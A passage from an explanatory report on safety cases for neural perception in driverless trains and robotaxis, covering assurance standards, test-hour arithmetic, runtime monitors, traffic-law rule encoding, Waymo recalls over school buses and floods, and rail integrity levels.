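ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both of these standards to AI components. It covers safety requirements, data, testing, safety analysis and software tools, and it calls for periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument once vehicles are in use. It is a publicly available specification, less formal than a full international standard.

| Document | Current edition | What the developer has to show |
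|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Third, March 2023 | That the safety case is complete and well supported |
| ISO 21448 | First, June 2022 | That the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, December 2024 | That the AI components create no unreasonable risk, including after changes in service |

ISO lists both of its documents for revision, and ISO has registered a project for a second edition of ISO 21448.

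### A compact case for the train

A case for the level-crossing train could begin with the top claim that, on this line, in daylight without fog and at up to 40 km/h, the train collides less than once in 100 million hours with an obstacle it had room to avoid. The collision rate is illustrative. The words "had room to avoid" exclude a car that drives through the barrier when the train is 50 m away, since no perception system could prevent that collision. A separate argument about barriers and warning lights has to cover it.

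Six claims together would support the top claim:

- Braking: the train stops within 105 m, including the delay of 1.5 seconds.
- Detection: the perception system registers every obstacle on the track before it is 105 m away.
- Description: no component then discards the obstacle or treats it as harmless.
- Range: the reported distance is never more than 15 m too long.
- Planning: if the other claims hold, the planner brakes in time.
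- Fallback: if perception or planning fails, the monitor notices and the fallback controller stops the train.

Brake tests support the first claim. The techniques from the earlier sections support the others, and each brings an assumption of its own:

| Technique | Claims it supports | Assumption it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about labels and time | Description, and detection if an object vanishes between images | The rules are true of real scenes, and the detector has reported the object at least once |
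| Agreement between sensors | Detection and range | The sensors do not make the same mistake at the same time |
| Error bound from past runs | Range | New approaches resemble the recorded ones |
| Reachability proof | Planning | The real speed, delay and brakes match the model |
| Monitor and fallback | Fallback | The monitor can detect the failure early enough, and a stopped train is safe |

The detection claim is the weakest, because most of the techniques in the table use only the detector's output. If the detector misses an obstacle, only a separate sensor or a check for positive evidence that the rails are clear can reveal the mistake.

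The range claim is also too weak numerically to support the top claim on its own. Suppose the train passes ten crossings an hour and, as before, one in 1,000 is obstructed. On average, the train then meets an obstacle every 100 hours, and an error bound with 95% confidence fails once every 2,000 hours. That is 50,000 times the collision rate the top claim allows, so the team would need evidence that all but about one in 50,000 of these errors are harmless.

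### Symbolic checks in published cases

In the train's assurance case, symbolic rules mainly support the claim about description. They could play a larger part in another design, and Hawkins and colleagues give a small example in AMLAS. Because people do not disappear, a car's software can ignore a gap of a few images in the detection of a pedestrian it has already identified. This temporal rule makes up for a known weakness of the network. The assurance case then has to show that the gaps are short and that the software had identified the pedestrian before the first gap.

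Two published cases show what evidence has mainly been relied on elsewhere. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. It follows AMLAS, a process that produces 34 items of safety evidence, so it centres on the component's requirements, data, training and testing. *ACCESS* (2024) describes an assurance case for an underwater vehicle that uses formal verification of the safety controller as evidence. This verification is symbolic reasoning about control and does not establish that the vehicle perceives its surroundings correctly.

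Neither is a clear example of an assurance case whose top claim would fail without a symbolic check on perception. It is unclear whether any developer has published one.

### Why testing alone falls short

To establish the top claim from operating experience alone, without this assurance argument, a railway would have to run the train for about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure.

The calculation assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate, r, and that the test conditions match those in service. The probability of seeing no failure in T hours is then e^(−rT). If the train really fails once in 100 million hours, it should have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test:

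- Condition: e^(−T ÷ 100,000,000) = 0.05
- Solution: T = 100,000,000 × ln 20 = 100,000,000 × 3.0 = 300 million hours

A worse train would be even less likely to pass, so a train that completes the test meets the target with 95% confidence. The same factor of three applies to other targets. If a fleet of 1,000 trains each runs 5,000 hours a year, the tests take this long:

| Target: less than one failure in | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
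|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 2 days |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 7 months |
| 100 million hours | 300 million | 60 years |

Testing can therefore support a modest target but not the one in the top claim. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the required test time from 300 million hours to about 474 million, even if the failure was bad luck. If the developers retrained the network in response, they would have a different system and could not simply count the earlier hours towards its total.

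### What can reduce the testing

Most hours in service provide little information because the track is clear, so engineers can place obstacles on a test track instead. With one obstructed crossing every 100 hours, the target allows one miss in a million obstructed approaches, so the team needs three million approaches without a miss. At 100 a day, that would still take 82 years. Simulation is much faster, but the team has to show that simulated images lead to the same errors as real ones. Hawkins and colleagues warn that simulators often reproduce sensor noise poorly.

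Adding a second sensor may not reduce testing further, because the team also has to show how often it catches the main detector's misses. Suppose radar catches 99 of every 100 obstacles that the detector misses. The detector may then miss one in 10,000 instead of one in a million, and showing this takes only 30,000 approaches, or 300 days. But showing that the radar catches 99% of the detector's misses takes about 300 misses, and a detector that misses one obstacle in 10,000 takes three million approaches to produce that many.

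The saving is therefore real only if the team has another reason to believe that the two sensors fail independently, such as different physical principles or separate training data. Engineers can also provoke misses by testing in low sun and fog, but those misses are not a representative sample.

Proofs and inspections can reduce testing of the simple components. Suppose that, before service begins, they justify 90% confidence that the fallback controller contains no dangerous fault at all. In the least favourable case, a faulty version would fail only slightly more often than the target allows, which makes it hard to expose. After T failure-free hours, confidence that the controller meets the target is:

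0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−T ÷ 100,000,000))

This reaches 95% after about 75 million hours, a quarter of the original figure. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence. If the engineers could justify 95% before service, they would need no further hours, so an optimistic estimate could replace the entire test. The method also helps little with the detector, because nobody could reasonably be 90% confident that a neural network never misses an obstacle.

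A railway can also collect evidence while limiting the consequences of failure, by running the train slowly or with an attendant who can brake. AMLAS allows a similar "shadow deployment", in which the new system runs alongside a stable one that stays in control. These hours count towards the target only if the team records every time the new system would have caused a collision without help.

All of these methods replace hours of testing with assumptions, which the team then has to state and defend in the case.

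### The danger of looking only for support

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. People whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She would have them look first for ways it could be unsafe.

A completed safety case can still miss serious dangers. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had recently been completed, but in his official review, published in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case had missed an opportunity to identify the dangers that led to the fire. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades.

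Besides confirmation bias, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists complaints about a lack of guidance on building effective arguments, dependence on the regulatory culture, and difficulty expressing confidence and uncertainty.

Defenders of safety cases reply that independent reviewers can correct the writers' bias, but this works only if the reviewers have the time, knowledge and authority to reject the case. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the standard's principal contributors, says the assessor may work for the developer. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable, while experts from the development team assess its technical substance. A complete and traceable case can still be wrong, and the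 people best placed to notice may be those who wrote it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave criticised that adviser's work.

Authors can also write their doubts into the case. Safety engineers call a specific reason why a claim might be false a defeater. For the train, the list could include:

- Detection: nobody has tested either sensor on a horse trailer.
- Range: all the calibration runs took place in summer.
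- Fallback: the monitor gets its distances from the same LiDAR software as the planner.

Each doubt stays open until someone removes it with evidence or changes the design. This gives the people writing the case a reason to look for problems, although they can still leave out doubts that never occur to them. An annex to ISO/PAS 8800 uses a related method, marking points in an example argument that need extra support.

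Evidence against the case is harder to overlook when it comes from operation. UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the assumptions in the case still hold. If the case assumes that the LiDAR and radar disagree about an obstacle once a month, but they are logged disagreeing once a day, the team has to explain the difference. A failed prediction can reveal a weakness before anyone is hurt, which decades of successful flights did not do for the Nimrod.

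Leveson's criticism of how people write safety cases is persuasive, but a checklist does not remove the bias either. A team that believes its train is safe can tick boxes as carelessly as it can write arguments. A safety case has the advantage of putting its assumptions in writing, where critics can challenge them.

### The assurance stack

The train's case combines test results, proofs and records from operation, which usually come from different teams. Zheng and colleagues propose an "assurance stack" that connects them through shared descriptions of objects, relations and interfaces. They designed it for systems that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data, such as vision-language models. It has three pillars and a layer that works during operation:

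| Part | What it contributes | Example on the train |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Symbolic world models and precisely defined interfaces | The range of the van, with its units, time and uncertainty |
| Testing | Failures, and the conditions in which they occur | The detector misses vans when the sun is low |
| Verification | Proven properties, monitors and safety limits | The planner brakes in time if the error stays within 15 m |
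| Runtime assurance | A Simplex architecture that enforces the limits | The fallback takes over when the sun is too low |

Each part of the assurance case affects the others. When a proof depends on a 15 m error bound, testers concentrate on errors of about that size. If they find an error of 18 m, the verification team has to change the bound and repeat the proof. Tests also help engineers choose the monitor's thresholds, such as how low the sun may be. Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold remains an empirical estimate even when the monitor's logic has been proved correct. For the same reason, they oppose merging proofs, statistics and field records into a single confidence score.

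Symbols can also help developers plan tests. Developers sometimes measure how many of a network's artificial neurons a set of tests activates, but Zheng and colleagues cite research in which higher coverage of this kind did not necessarily expose more faults. They suggest measuring which objects, relations and events the tests have covered. A tester could then see that the train has been tested with vans in front of trucks but never with a van partly hidden by a truck.

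Foundation models can help write tests as well as rules, provided an independent tool checks the results. SAFE, a system that Zheng and colleagues describe, uses a foundation model to turn accident reports into simulated scenarios. Such tests help counter confirmation bias because real accidents include situations that the developers might not have chosen.

The central step in an assurance case is combining different kinds of evidence into one claim about the whole system. Zheng and colleagues list this step as an open problem, and they do not present a complete case built with the stack.

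### Keeping the case valid after an update

An assurance case describes the train as it was when the team collected the evidence. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a continuous assurance case, which links every claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. New operating data can strengthen a claim, cast doubt on it or invalidate it. For example, a change in the weather can invalidate the calibration of a threshold in the monitor, even if it doesn't make the train unsafe.

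The links also show what a team must re-argue after an update. If a new component satisfies the same interface contract as the old one, Zheng and colleagues expect that the team may need to reassess only that component. If the meaning of its output changes, several later claims may fail. For the train, the work could be divided like this:

| Change | Claims to re-argue | Claims that can stand |
|---|---|---|
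| Retrained detector with the same outputs | Detection, description and range | Braking; planning too, if the error is still at most 15 m and the delay has not grown |
| Detector that reports the distance to a van's centre instead of its nearest side | Range, planning, fallback and every comparison with another sensor | Braking |
| New brakes | Braking, planning and fallback | Detection and description; range too, if the train still approaches crossings in the same way |

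The second change is easy to overlook because the software still receives a distance in metres and reports no error. If a five-metre van stands lengthways on the track, its nearest end is 2.5 m closer than its centre, which uses up half the train's original 5 m margin.

Testing a retrained detector against its own contract is not enough. The new detector may miss the same objects as the radar, whereas the old one missed different objects. The new detector and the radar could then each meet their individual targets but together miss more obstacles than before. Testing against a single component's contract does not detect this unless the contract also limits joint failures, so the team has to redo the assurance argument about agreement between the sensors after every retraining.

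AMLAS is similarly cautious and requires developers to repeat the deployment stage, including the integration tests, every time they update the component. That is a lot of work for a developer who updates a network every month. A separate monitor and fallback can reduce this work, as ASTM expects for aircraft, but only if neither depends on the network's output.

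## Road vehicles

Driverless taxis are the largest public test of neural perception in transport. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, provides more than half a million trips a week, according to a spokesperson quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Developers have published a lot about how they argue that such cars are safe, but they have published few of the rules that constrain the neural networks. Some of the most specific public information about those rules comes from recalls.

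### What the companies disclose

Waymo described the method behind its safety case in 2023. The top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the supporting arguments cover hazards from the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and operation in service. Outsiders can see how Waymo organises its evidence but cannot inspect most of it. Waymo later described its software as having a large network that outputs explicit objects and road layouts as well as learned representations, and a separate layer on the car that checks planned paths. It did not publish that layer's rules.

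In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns five principles of careful driving into formulas. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or assume that others will give way. They should take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another.

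For the car in front, RSS calculates the smallest safe gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − w² ÷ 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at B at most. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s²:

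- Distance covered during the response: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m
- Braking distance of the rear car, now at 21 m/s: 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 m
- Braking distance of the front car: 20² ÷ 16 = 25.0 m
- Smallest safe gap: 10.25 + 55.1 − 25.0 = 40.4 m

An engineer can prove that a car following this rule will not hit the car in front, provided the assumptions are true. The required gap depends on those assumptions, and falls to 32 m if the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s². Perception errors can also make the calculated gap too short. If the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but the software estimates 20 m/s, the software calculates a gap of 40.4 m when 45.1 m is required.

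Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs accurate positions and speeds from another part of the system. To get these, Mobileye builds one model of the surroundings from cameras and another from radar and LiDAR, which helps to the extent that the two models fail independently.

The principle about limited visibility is harder to apply. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's statement that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that is right, better detection would have made little difference, and the main question is whether 17 mph was too fast beside an SUV that could hide a child. RSS can supply a speed limit for such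 a place only after someone decides how fast a hidden child might run.

Nvidia and Wayve rely more on end-to-end networks, which turn camera images directly into a planned path. Nvidia pairs its end-to-end software with a second, conventional driving system as a safety guardrail. Wayve has published much more about its networks than about the explicit checks on them.

### What a check can use when one network does the driving

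An end-to-end network need not produce a list of objects, so label rules like those for ROAD-R may have nothing to test. Engineers still have several places to attach a check. For a car approaching a stopped school bus, they compare as follows:

| What the check examines | Error it could catch | What engineers must also establish |
|---|---|---|
| The planned path | The path passes the bus | Where the bus is and whether its signals are active, from a separate source |
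| An object list decoded from the network | The bus has contradictory labels | That the path depends on this list |
| Features inside the network | The network has not registered the bus | That the feature really stands for school buses |
| The model's written reasoning | The text mentions stopping but the path continues | That the text reflects how the model chose the path |

Checking the path is the most practical option because it works with any network. But as in any Simplex architecture, the monitor needs its own information about the bus, so engineers who remove the object list from the main system may have to build another for the monitor.

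Checks on internal features are less mature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) applies a sparse autoencoder to a planner that uses one front camera. The autoencoder is a network that converts the planner's internal values into features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers edited images to test whether the features responded to visible things, and found that altering individual features changed the planned path predictably. Such a feature could serve as a symbol that demonstrably influences the driving.

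The planner's positions were also closer to those in the recordings than three other planners' were, with an average distance of 1.40 m compared with 1.48 to 1.50 m. However, the planner did not control a car in this test, so its errors could not affect the next image. A safety monitor would also need proof that a feature is active whenever a school bus is present, and the feature's influence on the path does not prove this.

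Some models also explain their decisions in writing. NVIDIA's *Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation* (2026) describes Alpamayo, an open model that outputs a path and the reason for it, and presents this as enabling "safety auditing". This is a marketing claim, and a plausible explanation can be wrong. For example, a model might brake because the car ahead is braking, but cite a stopped school bus as the reason. The explanation would fit the scene, but the vehicle might not stop for the next bus if no other car were there.

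If a driving model's written explanation gives a bus as the reason for its chosen path, engineers can test this by removing the bus from the image and running the model again. If the path stays the same, the bus was probably not the reason. Repeating the test over many scenes would measure how often the explanations can be trusted. Without such tests, the explanations can help an investigator look for possible causes, but they are weak support for a claim in an assurance case.

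### Concepts that control the car

Researchers from MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional tried to make the explanation for a driving decision part of the decision itself. Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), published in Nature in September 2026, sits in the middle of an existing neural planner. It turns the planner's internal data into concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the final part of the planner has to use to choose a path. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples of driving scenes.

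In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the work, Tomov (2026) reports that CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1%. The team tested it with an earlier, experimental planner that had known gaps. In one test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. CW-Net's display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there.

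The explanation was faithful, because the concept did make the car stop, but the concept was false. A symbolic check could compare "stopped vehicle ahead" with the LiDAR data and flag the contradiction, which it could not do with an unexplained command to brake.

In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but CW-Net showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. A separate emergency system had stopped the car, and MIT News reports that the planner's own path would have led to a collision. MIT News attributes the error to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov writes that the vehicle did detect the cyclist but the planner did not base its decisions on that detection.

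The test shows that a safe outcome can hide a dangerous component. A team that counted those stops as successes would have credited the planner with an ability it lacked and had no warning of what could happen if the emergency system failed.

CW-Net also helped the safety driver on the track and participants in larger online studies predict what the car would do. These results are evidence that people understood the car better, but not that the car drove more safely on its own.

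### Turning traffic law into rules

A car's concepts and objects become legally useful only when software can compare them with traffic law. Engineers first have to turn each legal term into a predicate. For a school bus, "active" could mean that its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out, and "stopped" that the car is stationary in front of it. In the temporal logic introduced earlier, part of the law then reads:

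□ ( stopped ∧ active → ○ stopped )

Whenever the car has stopped for a bus with active signals, it must remain stopped at the next time step. A complete version of this rule needs exceptions. Texas law, for example, also lets a driver proceed once the bus moves off or the bus driver waves the car on, and does not require a stop for a bus on the other roadway of a divided highway.

Researchers have translated German motorway rules and right-of-way rules at junctions in this way, as Manas and colleagues describe in their survey. Some of the logics also measure how far a car is from breaking a rule. If the required gap is 36 m and the actual gap is 33 m, the result is −3 m instead of "false", so the planner can calculate how much to correct.

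Vague laws are harder to translate. German law requires a "sufficient" distance, and Maierhofer and colleagues worked with legal experts to quantify this, using court decisions and the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h. At 72 km/h, this gives 36 m, slightly less than the 40.4 m from the RSS example, so a car could keep a "sufficient" distance under one formal definition but not the other.

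Some researchers take the number from human behaviour instead. Yu and colleagues used records of hundreds of lane changes to decide how far a car has to move sideways before it interferes with another. McLachlan and colleagues allow 5% above the speed limit, to match how police enforce it. This makes the rules more realistic, but a car that follows them may still break the law as written.

Rules can also conflict. If a stalled lorry blocks the lane, a car may have to cross a solid line to get past. Manas and Paschke attach exceptions to each rule so that a monitor can tell justified violations from unjustified ones. Censi and colleagues rank the rules in a "rulebook", with avoiding harm to pedestrians above traffic law, and traffic law above customs such as taking turns when two lanes merge. When a car cannot obey every rule, it breaks the least important one.

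Language models could make it easier to cover the traffic laws of many jurisdictions. Cai and colleagues built an experimental system that finds the relevant law and uses a language model to apply it, concluding, for instance, that the car must stop for a school bus with flashing lights. Manas and colleagues warn that such models can invent rules or misread exceptions. They consider it safer for legal experts to write the rules in a restricted form of English, which software can translate into logic the same way every time.

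Most of this research covers only part of the traffic code, such as the rules for motorway driving. Encoding even one country's full code and keeping it up to date is still an unsolved problem.

Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reports on a commercial collaboration between Ignite, a software venture of the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella, and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung subsidiary. Their simulation-based software, intended for vehicle approval, stores traffic laws as rules in a database called RDFox and compares a car's decisions with them.

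Ignite claims that this produces "deterministic evidence" of safe and lawful behaviour for European type approval and shortens development. Oxford Semantic Technologies claims that it shows exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way. Neither vendor has given test results to support these claims. "Deterministic" means that the same inputs always lead to the same answer, which is useful for an audit but does not make the inputs correct. A database of this kind can show why the car acted as it did only if the recorded facts and rules determined the action. If a neural planner chose the action, the database can show whether it was lawful, but not why the planner chose it.

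### Cars that passed stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in the US repeatedly drove past school buses that were picking up or dropping off children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October, and Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says the cars had stopped or were stopping for the bus, but then moved off while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo attributes this to a software feature that keeps the cars from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it on to clear the path.

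In these cases, the software had evidently detected the bus and begun to apply the right rule, but it then gave precedence to a less important one. A rulebook that ranked "remain stopped for a school bus" above "do not obstruct priority vehicles" would have prevented this, and Waymo's remedy changed the priority in the same direction. A monitor with the formula above would also have stopped the car from moving off, provided the monitor received the correct state of the signals.

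The fault also shows how an update can invalidate an old safety argument. The feature for priority vehicles already existed and had not caused this behaviour before. According to Waymo, the problem began with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Tests of the new predictions alone might not have revealed the problem, because it arose from their combination with the unchanged feature.

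Waymo identified an event through its monitoring on 22 September that turned out to be the first known case. Engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

The recall report's field for the cause of the defect is blank, and Waymo does not explain whether the faulty priority came from a written rule or from a trained network. A written rule would be easier to correct. The timing is also uncertain. Blad reports that schools in Atlanta recorded nine violations from May 2025 onwards. If any of them happened before 20 August, the new prediction method cannot have caused it.

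Violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms.

According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car's software sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

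This failure differs from the one in the recall report. The rule about buses would have kept the car stopped, but a person supplied the wrong value for "active". A monitor using the same answer would have found no violation. It would have been safer to keep the car stopped unless its own cameras also showed that the signals were off.

The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not explain why the software needed the assistant's input, what images the assistant saw, or whether the car had detected the stop arms itself. It also does not establish that the other violations after the update happened in the same way.

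In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Both statements can be true if later changes succeeded where the recall did not.

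### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit. WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports that the water swept the car into a creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected "potentially untraversable" water and continued at reduced speed. Waymo describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. This looks like a failure to apply a suitable rule, because the car had detected the hazard.

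However, "potentially" could describe very different estimates. If the software calculated that the water was almost certainly too deep, its response was wrong. If it calculated a 1% chance, perception had underestimated the danger, and slowing down may have been what the designers intended for such a low probability. The report gives no probability or estimated depth, and the field for the cause is again blank. It also doesn't explain why the defect affects only faster roads. One speculative explanation is that designers were reluctant to let a car stop where others could hit it from behind.

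The report's chronology begins with the San Antonio event of 20 April. WPXI also mentions a car that was pulled from high water in the same city on 4 April, and others that stalled on a flooded street in Austin. The public record does not show whether those cars detected the water.

As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive during bad weather. This narrows the operational design domain, so the cars depend less on judging water depth, but it does not help if a road floods unexpectedly at a time or place the restrictions do not cover. In May, Waymo was still developing a final remedy.

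The cause of the defect behind Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones is unclear. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be an error in how the system ranks its rules and the second an error in perception, and they need different remedies.

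Similar incidents followed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo issued a second recall the same day as the first, for cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

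### What the law requires in December 2026

Regulators differ on whether a developer must present a safety case before its cars carry passengers:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Is a safety case required? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | Not as such, but an authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Due to take effect in January 2027 at the earliest | Yes |
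| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | An authority audits documents with much the same content |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Not in the Act itself, which leaves detailed requirements to regulations |
| US federal rules | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles | No |

The UN regulation on automated driving systems would cover far more than lane keeping. A UN working group agreed the text in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. The text combines a safety case with an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests of the vehicle, and monitoring in service. Countries that apply the regulation could accept each other's approvals.

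The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to analyse the hazards of its system, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and report on safety after approval. As adopted in 2022, it applied to small series, which for cars meant up to 1,500 of each type a year. Neither the EU nor the UN rules require symbolic checks on perception, but both require cars to obey traffic law, so machine-readable traffic rules could supply part of the evidence.

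The UK Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. According to Computer Weekly, British regulators have opened applications to run automated taxis, buses and private-hire cars ahead of the full scheme.

In the US, a driverless car that meets the ordinary safety standards needs no federal approval before it goes into service. Developers must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. States can add their own conditions, as California did for freeways.

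This system depends heavily on someone noticing a problem. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the school-bus investigation began after a media report of a single incident. NHTSA judged that earlier incidents were likely, partly because Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. A mandatory safety case would have given investigators a written claim about school buses to compare with the incidents. But to prevent the failure, the rules would also have needed to require Waymo to justify that claim again when it changed the prediction software in August.

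## Railways and aircraft

In the US, a robotaxi developer can put a car into service first and answer to the regulator afterwards. Trains and airliners need approval before they carry passengers, so an assessor has to accept a neural network before it has a service record. Both sectors also use mapped, regulated infrastructure, which provides more known information and rules for symbolic checks than a city street does.

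### Closed metros and open lines

Railways grade automation from GoA 0 to GoA 4. At GoA 2 the train drives itself but a driver watches the track, at GoA 3 only an attendant is on board, and at GoA 4 the train needs no staff. Driverless metros have run at GoA 4 for decades with very little perception, because tunnels, fences and, on many lines, platform doors keep people off the track, and the signalling system keeps trains apart. EN 62267, the standard for such metros, therefore requires little perception. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) explains that the train must detect a collision no later than the moment it touches the obstacle.

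That does not help on an open line, where trees fall on the track and people walk across it. The driver watches for obstacles there, and no product yet does this for a fully automatic main-line train, according to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug* (Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß), a report by the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility.

Distance is a large part of the difficulty. With the brakes and delay of the earlier example, a train at 120 km/h needs the following distance to stop:

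- Speed: 120 ÷ 3.6 = 33.3 m/s
- Distance covered during the delay: 33.3 × 1.5 = 50 m
- Braking distance: 33.3² ÷ (2 × 0.7) = 794 m
- Total: about 844 m

In a camera image 2,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a person at that distance is about one pixel wide. A lens that covers 6 degrees makes the person 11 pixels wide, but it has to point in the right direction on a bend.

### Integrity levels and the CENELEC standards

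CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, publishes the main safety standards for railway electronics. EN 50126 covers the life of a system from the first hazard analysis to scrapping. EN 50129 sets out the safety case for electronic signalling, and EN 50716 covers software. The standards grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Dangerous failures of a SIL 1 function must occur less than once in 100,000 hours, and the limit is ten times stricter at each further level, reaching once in 100 million hours for SIL 4. Nobody can measure such rates for software, so the standards prescribe more demanding development methods at each level.

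*Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025), an assessment for the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, found that EN 50126 and EN 50129 still apply unchanged to the train as a whole when it includes learned components. The software standard, EN 50716, however, lists machine learning as "not recommended" at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4. A developer may depart from the standard with a justification, but a neural network would also fail to meet many of its other requirements for activities and documents, so the justification would have to cover those as well.

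The caution has a good technical basis. Engineers can prevent many errors in ordinary software through disciplined design or find them through analysis, but Röhrig argues that only tests can expose the errors of a trained network. The safety case therefore depends mainly on testing, which can never cover every situation. Faults in the training tools can also corrupt the network, and users cannot fully check what these tools produce.

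### The driver as the standard of comparison

EU Regulation No. 402/2013 on railway risk gives developers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable. They can follow an established code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for neural obstacle detection, and metros are too different to use for comparison. That leaves an explicit estimate or a comparison with the human driver.

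There are no good figures on train drivers' performance either. To help fill this gap, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) reports 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distance from the obstacle, taken in controlled experiments that varied the speed and the obstacle's size and contrast.

Human drivers may be a low standard for automated trains. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, cite a study in which drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility. Assuming instead that drivers make one error in 1,000 hours leads to fairly strict requirements for the machine. Requiring a machine to be "as good as a driver" can therefore justify very different targets. The 30% presumably reflects long braking distances as much as poor eyesight,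 and a better detector cannot compensate for those distances unless it sees farther than a person does.

### The target for safe.trAIn

The most thorough public attempt to meet these standards is the German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025. Siemens led 16 partners, including three inspection companies, in designing obstacle detection for a driverless regional train and an accompanying safety case. They aimed to show that the approach was sound on a prototype in simulation, not to deliver a finished product or a complete safety case.

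The system had to detect people on the track and large objects that could endanger the passengers. Risk analysis gave a target of at most 1% for the probability of failure on demand, so the system may miss at most one obstacle in 100. In the keynote *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025), one of the Siemens researchers, equates this probability with 1 minus recall. Meller and colleagues equate the 1% target with SIL 2.

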